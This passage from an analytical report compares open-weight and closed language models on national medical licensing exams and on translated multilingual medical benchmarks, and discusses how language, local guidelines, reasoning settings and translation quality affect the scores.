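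GPT-4o did worst on the Chinese questions in which candidates match several descriptions to one list of five answers, getting 72% correct compared with 95% for R1. There were only 60 of these questions, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Across all 198 questions in Chinese, GPT-4o got about 81% correct, again well above its score in the 2021 exam study.

Closed Chinese models also did well on specialist exams. *Tests of large language models' medical competence* compared ten chatbots on a Chinese exam in rehabilitation medicine. The closed models ERNIE X1 Turbo and Doubao-1.5-pro scored highest, with 93.5% and 91.5%. Chinese models averaged 90.4% and the others 84.3%.

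*Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 562 mock questions for the exam that radiation oncologists in China take for promotion to attending physician. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3 Max scored 86.3%, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 85.2%, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash 82.6% and GPT-5 75.1%. The researchers ran the tests in the second half of November 2025, before the official release of DeepSeek V3.2, so they probably used V3.2-Exp, the experimental version from September.

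The closed and open Chinese models' scores differed by only six questions, while GPT-5 was 10 points behind DeepSeek. Chinese training is therefore a better explanation for DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5 than open weights.

"Chinese training" could mean better command of the language or more knowledge of how medicine is practised in China. Zhou and colleagues looked for evidence of the second in GPT-5's 140 mistakes, 76 of which came with an explanation clear enough to classify. In 33 of these, they judged that GPT-5 had followed international guidelines that differ from Chinese ones, and in 16 that it had quoted Western statistics. The other 27 were ordinary errors of fact or logic.

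When asked what share of all cancers are head and neck tumours, GPT-5 gave the US figure of under 5%. The expected answer was 5% to 10%, because some of these tumours are more common in China. Some of the researchers' other classifications of errors are debatable. They count GPT-5's dose of 40 to 45 Gy for early seminoma, a testicular cancer, as a difference in guidelines, but it looks like a mistake because Western guidelines also recommend a much lower dose.

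Even so, local knowledge could account for most of the gap. If GPT-5 had given the expected Chinese answer in all 49 cases, it would have scored 83.8%, 1.4 points behind DeepSeek. Part of DeepSeek's lead therefore comes from giving the answers Chinese examiners expect, which is useful to a doctor in China but would not make the model better elsewhere.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning supports the same explanation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the model often referred to textbooks from the People's Medical Publishing House, which the exam board uses to settle disputed questions. They also note that 51 of the 600 questions on the 2021 exam were about tuberculosis, which is about 13 times as common in China as in the United States.

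Language seems to matter as well. Translation into English raised GPT-4o's score on the 2021 exam but not GPT-5's on the radiation oncology questions, and neither model matched DeepSeek. The researchers cannot fully separate the two effects because none of the companies publishes a breakdown of its training data.

### Three years of nursing exams

The longest series of results comes from China's licensing exam for nurses. Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From knowledge to judgment*, collected 9,800 text questions from the 2022 to 2025 exams and related practice material. They asked each model for a single letter, with no worked examples. These are the models with scores for 2025:

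| Model | Weights | Developer's country | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Open | China | 75.1% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | China | Not tested | 77.9% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | Closed | China | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | US | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Hunyuan-Large | Unclear | China | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | US | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | US | 70.3% | 73.2% |
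| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | US | 69.5% | 72.5% |

Tencent published the weights of Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, but the study dates its Hunyuan model to 2023, so it is unclear which version the researchers tested. The Qwen2.5 models were released in September 2024, which matches the release quarter given in the study, and include open-weight versions with up to 72 billion parameters.

This table is the clearest evidence that open weights don't explain why open-weight models lead in China. The two best models have open weights, but so does the worst. Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.3 points lower than Qwen2.5, even though it is far larger than the published Qwen2.5 models and came out only two months earlier.

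Zhan and colleagues report that the average lead of Chinese models over international ones fell from 6.1 points in 2023 to 4.2 in 2024 and 3.0 in 2025. Most of the apparent decline occurs because the 2023 international average includes GPT-3.5, which scored 49.1% and was not in the later comparisons. Without it, the Chinese lead in 2023 would have been 2.9 points, about the same as in 2025.

The best Chinese model's lead over the best international model also shows no steady trend. It was 4.5 points in 2023, 3.0 in 2024 and 3.8 in 2025. The results include open-weight models only from 2024, when Qwen2.5 led ERNIE 4.0, the best closed model, by 1.5 points. Qwen2.5 led by 2.1 points in 2025, but the closed models were getting old by then, and the study included none of OpenAI's reasoning models.

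Better models also don't account for all of the rise in scores from year to year. Llama 3.1 405B gained 3 points between 2024 and 2025, even though its weights hadn't changed. The 2025 questions were probably easier, which would help explain why every other model with scores for both years gained about 3 or 4 points.

### Brazil's 2026 exam

In Brazil, the order is reversed. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (2026) tested seventeen models on the 2026 ENAMED, the exam for students finishing a medical degree. The exam has 100 questions, one of which the exam board cancelled. Each model answered all the questions five times, with the questions and options reordered each time. The instructions were in Portuguese.

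The researchers divided the models into ten "frontier" models and seven open-weight or small ones. They put DeepSeek V3.2-Exp among the commercial frontier models, although its weights are public. The table groups all seventeen by whether their weights are open.

| Closed models | Score | Open-weight models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcot | 97.0% | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | GPT-OSS 120B | 82.2% |
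| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | Llama 4 Scout | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 91.9% | Qwen3 8B | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | Gemma 3 27B | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | Ministral 3B | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.9% | Phi-4 | 59.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | Gemma 3 4B | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.7% | | |

The reported gap between the best model in the study's open-weight group and the leading closed models is 12 to 15 points. Moving DeepSeek into that group reduces the gap to 8 to 11 points. DeepSeek scored 8.7 points below GPT-5 and made 2.5 times as many mistakes, although it came out nearly two months later.

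Charcot, from the Brazilian company Voa Health, is a specialised medical system for Brazilian Portuguese. The company doesn't disclose how it works, and the system may look up national guidelines before answering. As in China, some questions test local practice. On one about a tuberculosis patient who had abandoned treatment, Charcot followed the Brazilian health ministry's recommendations in all five runs, while several general models did not.

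DeepSeek V3.2-Exp may have been at a disadvantage, because its reasoning mode is optional and the researchers don't mention turning it on, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason by default. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model and is 16 months older than DeepSeek's model, still scored about 5 points higher than it. On the 2024 Chinese exam, GPT-4o scored 4.8 points lower than DeepSeek-R1.

The published margins of error understate the uncertainty in these scores because they cover only the variation between a model's five runs. GPT-5's published interval is 92.9% to 95.4%, but with only 99 questions, sampling error is about 4.6 points either way. GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek is still probably real, because the models answered the same questions, but its true size could be several points larger or smaller.

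The exam board also corrected the answer to one question after the researchers had begun their analysis. All seventeen models had chosen the corrected answer, so the change would raise every score by about a point. The gap would stay the same, but the ratio of DeepSeek's mistakes to GPT-5's would rise from 2.5 to 2.9.

### Small models on Brazil's exam for foreign graduates

*Performance Comparison of Large Language Models on Brazil's Medical Revalidation Exam* (Bessa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) appears to show a much larger gap. It used 771 text questions from the 2017 to 2023 Revalida exams. GPT-4o averaged 63.9%, while the best of four open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored no higher than 22% on any exam.

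That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of openness, because the open-weight models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran at 4-bit precision, while GPT-4o is probably many times larger. The closed models also received a short introduction, while the open ones received only the questions. Qwen 2.5 7B often failed to choose an option, including on 96% of the questions in one exam. A score near or below chance reflects a model's failure to follow the format rather than its medical knowledge.

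GPT-4o's low average is also suspect and may reflect a problem with the procedure. When Bessa and colleagues asked it to explain its answers to the 2024 exam, it got 76 of 86 questions right, or 88%. They also cite earlier research in which GPT-4 scored 87.7% on one of the 2022 exams. Two researchers had separately entered the questions from the 2017 to 2023 exams, and on one of the 2017 exams GPT-4o's two sets of answers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

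### Portugal

*Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese* (Abrantes, 2025) makes a fairer comparison because it uses two large models released two months apart, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Abrantes tested them in January 2025 on 148 text questions from Portugal's 2023 residency entrance exam, which ranks medical graduates for specialist training, as Spain's MIR does.

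Each model answered every question five times under each of five prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Points gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86.5% | 78.4% | 8.1 |
| Short instruction | 88.5% | 79.7% | 8.8 |
| Long instruction | 87.2% | 79.1% | 8.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 78.4% | 10.8 |
| Prompt written by the model | 83.1% | 71.6% | 11.5 |

GPT-4o led under every prompt Abrantes used. On their best results, GPT-4o scored 9.5 points higher than Llama, which made 1.9 times as many mistakes. Most of the lead came from internal medicine, which had 81 of the 148 questions. Llama did better in psychiatry, but that section had only 15 questions.

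GPT-4o and Llama had tied at 88.2% on Vals AI's MedQA test. In Portuguese, GPT-4o did about as well as it had on MedQA, while Llama scored roughly 8 to 10 points lower under most of the prompts. The exams differ in content as well as language, so this comparison doesn't precisely measure the effect of Portuguese, but it suggests that models that tie in English can differ substantially in another language.

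Abrantes wrote the instructions in English and left the questions in Portuguese. This may have favoured GPT-4o if it is better at switching between languages, but the gap was almost as large when the prompt contained only the question.

### Spain's exams for pharmacists and biologists

*Benchmarking Open- and Closed-Source Large Language Models in Spanish Health Specialized Examinations* (Calvera-Rayo, Verdú and colleagues, 2026) tested both closed and open-weight models, unlike the MIR study of small models. It used Spain's 2024 exams for selecting pharmacists (FIR) and biologists (BIR) for specialist training. Each exam has 200 questions.

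| Model | Weights | FIR | BIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| o3 | Closed | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 89.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 51.0% | 87.0% |

On the biologists' exam, R1 scored three questions below Grok 4, and all four leading models were close to full marks. On the pharmacists' exam, R1 made 22 mistakes, compared with 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. R1's scores would still have put it first among the human candidates on both exams.

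The gap on the pharmacists' exam reflects more than performance on text, because the researchers submitted each question as a picture and some questions included images. The models' mistakes clustered in image and chemistry questions. R1 cannot interpret images itself, so missing information may explain some of its lost marks.

Uploading the whole exam as one document raised Qwen3's score on the biologists' exam from 87% to 97.5% and lowered Grok 4's from 99.5% to 51.5%. Neither change can reflect a difference in knowledge, so the ranking of models on these exams should be treated with caution.

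### Poland's exam for anaesthetists

Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, tested five models on Poland's board exam in anaesthesiology and intensive care. They used two sittings of the exam, each with 120 questions in Polish, and asked the models for only the letter of the best answer.

| Model | Weights | Released | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 | Both |
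|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Mar 2025 | 85.8% | 93.3% | 89.6% |
| Grok 3 | Closed | Feb 2025 | 79.2% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Jan 2025 | 81.7% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | Dec 2025 | 82.5% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Sep 2025 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 81.3% |

On this exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only closed model ahead of R1. It came out two months after R1 and scored 6.7 points higher, and R1 made 1.6 times as many mistakes. R1 was level with the other three closed models, including GPT-5.2, which came out almost eleven months after it.

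GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done poorly because of their settings. Wojtas and colleagues used each developer's default API settings, under which those two models don't reason at length unless the user turns that on. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always reason. In the spring sitting, Gemini correctly answered every question that GPT-5.2 got right and 14 more. With reasoning on for all the models, R1 might have come last or close to it.

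Gemini's lead over R1 is also less certain than its lead over GPT-5.2. After correction for the number of comparisons, the lead over R1 in the spring sitting was not statistically significant, and in the autumn sitting the models as a group did not differ significantly.

### Which comparisons are fair

The table gives the best closed-weight and open-weight scores for each exam, with gaps calculated before rounding. A negative gap means the open-weight model scored higher. For the 2024 Chinese exam, the table instead uses DeepSeek-V3.2, the open-weight model closest in age to GPT-5.2, although the older R1 scored a point higher.

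| Exam | Best closed score | Best open score | Points gap | Release of open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, licensing, 2021 | ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, 95.3% | DeepSeek-R1, 96.0% | −0.6 | 3 months earlier |
| Same exam, OpenAI's models only | o3-mini, 75.8% | DeepSeek-R1, 96.0% | −20.1 | 11 days earlier |
| China, licensing, 2024 | GPT-5.2, 89.3% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 91.0% | −1.7 | 10 days earlier |
| China, licensing, 2025 | GPT-5.2, 89.3% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 94.7% | −5.3 | 10 days earlier |
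| China, 198 questions in two languages | Doubao-1.5-pro, 92.0% | DeepSeek-R1, 91.0% | 1.0 | 2 days earlier |
| China, radiation oncology | Qwen 3 Max, 86.3% | DeepSeek V3.2, 85.2% | 1.1 | Probably the same month |
| China, nursing, 2025 | ERNIE 4.0, 76.7% | Qwen2.5, 78.8% | −2.1 | 11 months later |
| Brazil, ENAMED, 2026 | Charcot, 97.0% | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, 85.7% | 11.3 | Unknown |
| Same exam, general models only | GPT-5, 94.3% | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, 85.7% | 8.7 | 2 months later |
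| Brazil, Revalida, 2017–2023 | GPT-4o, 63.9% | Llama 3.1 8B, 22% at most | At least 42 | 2 months later |
| Portugal, residency entrance, 2023 | GPT-4o, 89.2% | Llama 3.1 405B, 79.7% | 9.5 | 2 months later |
| Spain, pharmacists, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, 96.5% | DeepSeek-R1, 89.0% | 7.5 | 2 to 3 months earlier |
| Spain, biologists, 2024 | Grok 4, 99.5% | DeepSeek-R1, 98.0% | 1.5 | 6 months earlier |
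| Poland, anaesthesiology, two sittings | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89.6% | DeepSeek-R1, 82.9% | 6.7 | 2 months earlier |

The fairest comparisons are on the 2024 and 2025 Chinese exams and the Portuguese exam, where large general models of similar age answered the same text questions in the same way. The Polish comparison is nearly as good, since both models reason by default. The ENAMED comparison between general models is also nearly as good, apart from the doubt about DeepSeek's reasoning mode. Three comparisons are less informative because Revalida sets a very large model against a tiny one, the pharmacists' exam includes images, and scores on the biologists' exam are close to the maximum.

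In the rows that compare models fairly, DeepSeek scored 2 to 5 points higher than OpenAI's models in Chinese, while closed models led by 7 to 10 points in Portuguese and Polish. The 2024 and 2025 Chinese tests included no closed Chinese model, and one might well have matched DeepSeek.

All the open-weight models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. The table doesn't include DeepSeek V4 Pro, which nearly tied with two closed models on MedQA in September 2026, so the gaps in Portuguese and Polish may have narrowed since.

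## The same questions translated, from German to Zulu

National exams differ in content and difficulty as well as language, so comparing scores across them can't isolate how much of a gap comes from language. Translating a single set of questions removes most of the differences in content and difficulty. If a closed model leads an open one by 1 point in the original language and by 13 points in a translation, the extra 12 points come from the new language or from the translation itself.

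### German, French and Italian

Switzerland offers its licensing exam in three languages, and professional medical translators prepare each version of the official practice questions. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues gave five models 114 of these questions in German, French and Italian. The practice website marks answers but doesn't publish the answer key, so the models are unlikely to have memorised it.

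Across all the runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 87% and GPT-4o 84%. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 scored 73%, Llama 3.1 405B 69% and Llama 3.3 70B 64%. The best closed model led the best open one by 14 points and made about half as many mistakes, even though all three languages have plenty of text to train on.

The language of the questions had a modest effect. Scores in French did not differ significantly from those in German, but the odds of a correct answer in Italian were 0.64 times the odds in German. A model that gets 80% right in German would therefore get about 72% right in Italian.

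The language of the instructions mattered more. Strasser and colleagues wrote them once in English and once in the language of the question, and English instructions raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.81. A model that scored 70% with instructions in the question's language would score about 81% with English ones. The two closed models did about equally well either way, while the Llama models did worst with French and Italian instructions. The models had to reply with letters only, in at most ten tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could be marked wrong. Some of the gap may therefore reflect trouble following instructions rather than weaker medical knowledge.

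Translated questions also still reflect medical practice in the country they come from. One Swiss question describes a two-year-old who has just had a short seizure with a fever. Claude chose the emergency centre, but the official answer was a same-day appointment at the family practice, which is only possible where such appointments are available.

### Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof

The largest study of this kind, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used GlobMed-Bench to test 12 closed and 44 open-weight models in 12 languages. Eight of these are well resourced. The other four, Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, are lower-resource, meaning they have little digital text or labelled data to train on.

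Software first picked out the medical terms in each question and looked them up in a dictionary, which did not cover any of the four African languages. A Claude model then drafted a translation, and two further AI steps criticised and revised it. Medical experts checked samples of the translations, including 300 each in Swahili and Yoruba.

On average across all languages and tasks, the best closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.25%, just ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini. The best open-weight models were gpt-oss-120B, with 74.74%, and DeepSeek-R1, with 74.56%. All four came out in 2025, so their release dates don't differ much. GPT-5 scored 75.98%, but Yang and colleagues ran it at minimal reasoning effort, so it could probably have scored higher.

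These averages understate the gap on exam questions because two of the six datasets, BioNLI and MedNLI, are inference tasks, which test whether one statement follows from another. BioNLI is a particularly poor measure of language ability. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58% on it in English and 69% in Wolof, perhaps because it chose the more common answer when it couldn't process the language.

The overall average weights each dataset equally, so it can be recalculated without the two inference tasks. Using one run's scores for MedNLI, the new averages are about 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 78.5% for gpt-oss-120B. The gap between the best closed and best open model grows from 2.5 points to 3.7, and R1 makes 1.2 times as many mistakes as Gemini.

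HeadQA, one of the remaining four datasets, shows how the gap changes with language. Its questions come from Spain's entrance exams for specialist health posts and were originally in Spanish.

| Model | Weights | Spanish | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 90.6% | 88.2% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 90.5% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
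| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Closed | 90.9% | 86.7% | 79.6% | 71.6% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 89.9% | 84.1% | 77.4% | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 90.1% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 69.3% | 54.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 88.3% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 68.3% | 52.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open | 86.0% | 77.8% | 65.9% | 50.9% | 18.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Open | 84.7% | 69.0% | 69.1% | 62.0% | 33.7% |
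| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | Open | 82.2% | 36.9% | 12.1% | 17.7% | 14.7% |

(Gemini's Zulu and Wolof scores are averages of two runs. The others are averages of five.)

In Spanish, the best closed and open models score less than a point apart, but Gemini leads the best open model by 4 points in Swahili, 6 in Zulu, 11 in Yoruba and 13 in Wolof. In Wolof, DeepSeek-R1 makes 1.6 times as many mistakes as Gemini.

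Most of that lead is specific to Gemini. DeepSeek-R1 is within 3 points of GPT-5 in Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba, and beats it by 8 points in Wolof. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, but o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 18 points below DeepSeek-R1 in Wolof.

The loss is much larger for models that a hospital can run on one graphics card. MedGemma 27B is less than 5 points behind Gemini in Spanish but 18 points behind in Zulu and 60 in Wolof. Qwen3 8B does worse than guessing in three of the four African languages, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer letter. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do worse in these languages because the training data contain too little general and medical text in them, and because software splits their words into more fragments.

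HeadQA may make open models look better than they are, because its questions and answers have been public since 2019 and the models could have memorised them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 88% to 89% on it in German and French, but GPT-4o led by 11 points on the Swiss questions. The Swiss study's strict reply format may also have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage.

### Nine languages with every translation checked

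Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HealMed*, found a much wider gap. They selected 1,000 English examples and translated them into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. A medical expert scored each translation and corrected it where necessary, then a second expert independently scored the original and fixed any remaining errors.

The researchers tested five closed and nine open-weight models, counting Qwen3 32B twice because they ran it with and without its reasoning mode. In the languages they treated as lower-resource (Thai, Swahili and Zulu), the closed models averaged 79% to 84%, while no open-weight model averaged more than 60%.

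Those averages cover 600 questions, half of which are inference tasks. The table gives the average for only the four exam-style datasets, which have 75 questions each. It includes all the closed models and five of the open ones.

| Model | Weights | Released | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | Dec 2025 | 90.3% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | Mar 2026 | 86.7% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
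| o4-mini | Closed | Apr 2025 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | May 2026 | 91.3% | 84.0% | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | Jun 2026 | 87.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | Open | Apr 2025 | 83.3% | 83.0% | 66.3% | 27.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open | May 2025 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | Dec 2024 | 79.7% | 74.0% | 63.0% | 34.7% |
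| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | Dec 2024 | 75.7% | 75.7% | 57.7% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | Mar 2025 | 67.3% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 46.3% |

On these questions, the best open model was 8 points behind the best closed one in English, 6 in Thai, 22 in Swahili and 37 in Zulu. Each score has a sampling error of about 3 to 6 points either way, far too small to explain the gaps in Swahili and Zulu.

Across all 14 models and both kinds of task, scores in Thai were 5.9 points lower than in English, about the same loss as in Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5). The loss was 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu, so an average over "lower-resource languages" depends heavily on which languages it includes. All nine open-weight models lost at least 20 points in Zulu, while every closed model lost less.

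Open models also had trouble writing in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.5 graded the answers to the 400 open-ended questions in each language on a scale of 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-5.4 in English (4.31 to 4.10) but lower in Zulu (3.33 to 4.23). Across the ten models in this part of the study, 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed languages. The Zulu grades are uncertain because the researchers compared GPT-5.5's grading with medical experts' grading only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and the two agreed poorly in Japanese.

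### Why the two studies disagree

Several researchers worked on both studies, and *HealMed* started from GlobMed's translations for every language except Thai. The results differ mainly because *HealMed* left out DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and Llama 4 Maverick, the three best open models in GlobMed-Bench.

Three of the five closed models in *HealMed* are also newer than any of the open ones. They came out between March and June 2026, while the newest open model dates from May 2025. But age explains less of the gap than it seems to, because the closed model o4-mini came out 13 days before the open Qwen3 32B and still beat it by 19 points in Swahili and 53 in Zulu.

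But stronger open models than Qwen3 32B existed at the time. On HeadQA in GlobMed-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was only 2.6 points behind o4-mini in Swahili and 5.1 in Zulu, although R1 is three months older. Since o4-mini scored similarly on HeadQA in both studies, R1 would probably have come much closer to the closed models in *HealMed* than any of the open models tested there.

The procedure may also have lowered the open models' scores. On HeadQA, five of the seven open-weight models that appear in both studies scored lower in *HealMed* than in GlobMed-Bench in both Swahili and Zulu. DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.0% rather than 77.1% in Swahili, and Qwen2.5 72B scored 9.3% rather than 44.0% in Zulu. With only 75 questions, the sampling error can reach 11 points either way, which is too small to explain a drop that large.

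A likely cause is the 32-token limit on each exam answer. A model that started with an explanation in Zulu could reach the limit before giving the letter of its answer. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B averaged less than 5% on the Zulu exam questions, well below chance, which suggests a problem with the format. This is still a weakness for anyone using the model in Zulu, but it may be easier to fix than missing medical knowledge. Yang and colleagues have raised small models' scores in these languages by training them on translated questions.

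A panel matched by date would pair GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 with large open-weight models from the same spring, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. For 2025, it would pair o4-mini and GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Researchers would have to run reasoning models, including GPT-5, at their normal reasoning effort and count unusable replies separately from wrong answers. Until someone runs such a test, GlobMed-Bench is the better guide to the gap between the best models, and *HealMed* mainly shows how badly many other open models do in Swahili and Zulu.

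### How translation changes the scores

A poor translation can make a question harder or impossible to answer. The *HealMed* reviewer instructions give the example of "bachelor's degree" translated as "single man's degree". A correct translation can also be unnatural. Thai doctors use the English names for many technical terms, so a question that translates every term into Thai may be harder for them to follow than one that leaves some in English.

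The researchers ran all 14 models on both the original machine translations and the corrected versions, then subtracted any change in the models' English scores, since the English questions had not needed translation. Corrections raised some scores and lowered others. On the exam and inference questions, the average size of the change was 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, and it was smaller in all the better-resourced languages.

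Some of this movement is probably noise. The reviewers changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu and 1.8% in Swahili, compared with 9.1% in Thai. The models also answered each question only once, with some randomness in their replies. If a model's answers change between right and wrong on a tenth of 75 questions from one run to the next, its score will typically move by about 3 points even when the text stays the same. Such changes are more common when models are guessing, so scores would tend to move most in Zulu even without the reviewers' edits.

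Translation effects of this size are too small to explain gaps of 22 and 37 points. They are as large as the 4-point and 6-point gaps on HeadQA in GlobMed-Bench, but they don't cancel those gaps, because the closed and open models were given the same translations. A bad translation would widen the gap only if it lowered the open models' scores more.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, answered 78% of the Wolof questions and 84% of the Zulu ones correctly, so most of them must have remained answerable after translation. DeepSeek-R1's 66% and MedGemma 27B's 18% in Wolof therefore mostly reflect the models' own difficulties with the language rather than problems with the translation.

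## Whether reasoning and medical training explain the gap

Withholding a model's weights doesn't make it more accurate, so if closed-weight models score higher, the cause must be some other difference that tends to accompany closed weights. They may be larger or newer than the open-weight models in the same study, or have better training data. They may also have had more training in reasoning or medicine, or use more computation for each answer. Few studies change one of these factors and hold the rest fixed.

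### Open and closed models from the same developer

Comparing a closed and an open model from the same company removes some of the differences in data and methods. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested two such pairs. The last three columns give the closed model's lead in points.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Closed model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 120B, Aug 2025 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Jul 2026 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
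| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 35B, Feb 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus, Jun 2026 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

On MedQA, the open models made 1.8 and 1.5 times as many mistakes as their closed counterparts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from a third company, came much closer to those two closed models.

The models in each pair still differ in age, by eleven months for OpenAI and four for Alibaba. They probably differ in size too, but neither company has published the size of its closed model, so it can only be estimated roughly from prices. Based on the researchers' bills, Luna cost about $1.80 per million tokens and Qwen 3.7 Plus about $0.70, compared with $1.30 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and $0.14 for V4 Flash (284 billion). These prices would fit closed models with many hundreds of billions of parameters. But prices also depend on profit margins and competition, and the much smaller MedGemma 27B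 cost $4 per million tokens from a different provider.

Release dates explain little of the gap between OpenAI's closed and open models on MedQA. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B in the same month, but on the Vals AI leaderboard GPT-5 scored 96.3%, about 2 to 5 points higher than GPT-OSS 120B, which scored between 91% and 94%.

Reasoning settings may explain much of the gap between Alibaba's models. Qwen 3.5 35B scored about 4 points below Qwen 3.7 Plus across the four question sets, but it ran with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off lowered the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B's score by about 2.9 points on the same sets. If reasoning helped the 35B model as much, the gap would shrink to about 1 point.

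### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training usually comes after a language model has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text and then learned from examples of good replies. The developer gives the model problems with known answers and has it write several attempts at each. A program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model learns to work through a question before answering, without anyone writing out the steps for it. DeepSeek and Alibaba used this kind of reinforcement learning to train R1 and QwQ-32B, respectively.

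Medical questions can serve as the training problems. In *Medmarks*, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of question at once. One program checked its medical calculations, another checked its multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged its diagnoses.

Distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, is cheaper. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter version of R1 this way, starting from a Llama model.

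Reasoning should help most when a model has the facts but fails to combine them, as when a question describes symptoms and asks for the treatment without naming the disease. Bi and colleagues found some support for this when they used three language models to classify wrong answers. Missing knowledge accounted for 42% of errors by reasoning models and 35% by the other models, while invented claims accounted for 14% of errors by reasoning models and 29% by the others. These figures are rough because two clinically trained researchers agreed with the classification in only 87 of 100 cases.

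### A lead of 20 to 40 points?

The largest published estimate of the benefit of reasoning comes from the same study, in which Bi and colleagues tested 172 open-weight models on 326,100 questions. They report that reasoning models scored 20 to 40 points higher than general-purpose ones. DeepSeek's R1 models averaged 68.9%, compared with 41.0% for Qwen3, 42.1% for Qwen2.5 and 35.1% for Llama.

Those averages don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the families differ in age and size. The Llama group goes back to Llama 2, released in 2023, and the Qwen groups include models with as few as half a billion parameters. Bi and colleagues also classed OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as general-purpose, although they are reasoning models.

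Language matters even more, because almost all of the questions are in Chinese and only 453 are in English. On the US licensing questions, the 70-billion-parameter R1 scored 95.5% and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.0%. On the Chinese exams, R1 led by almost 30 points, with 81.5% to Llama's 52.0%.

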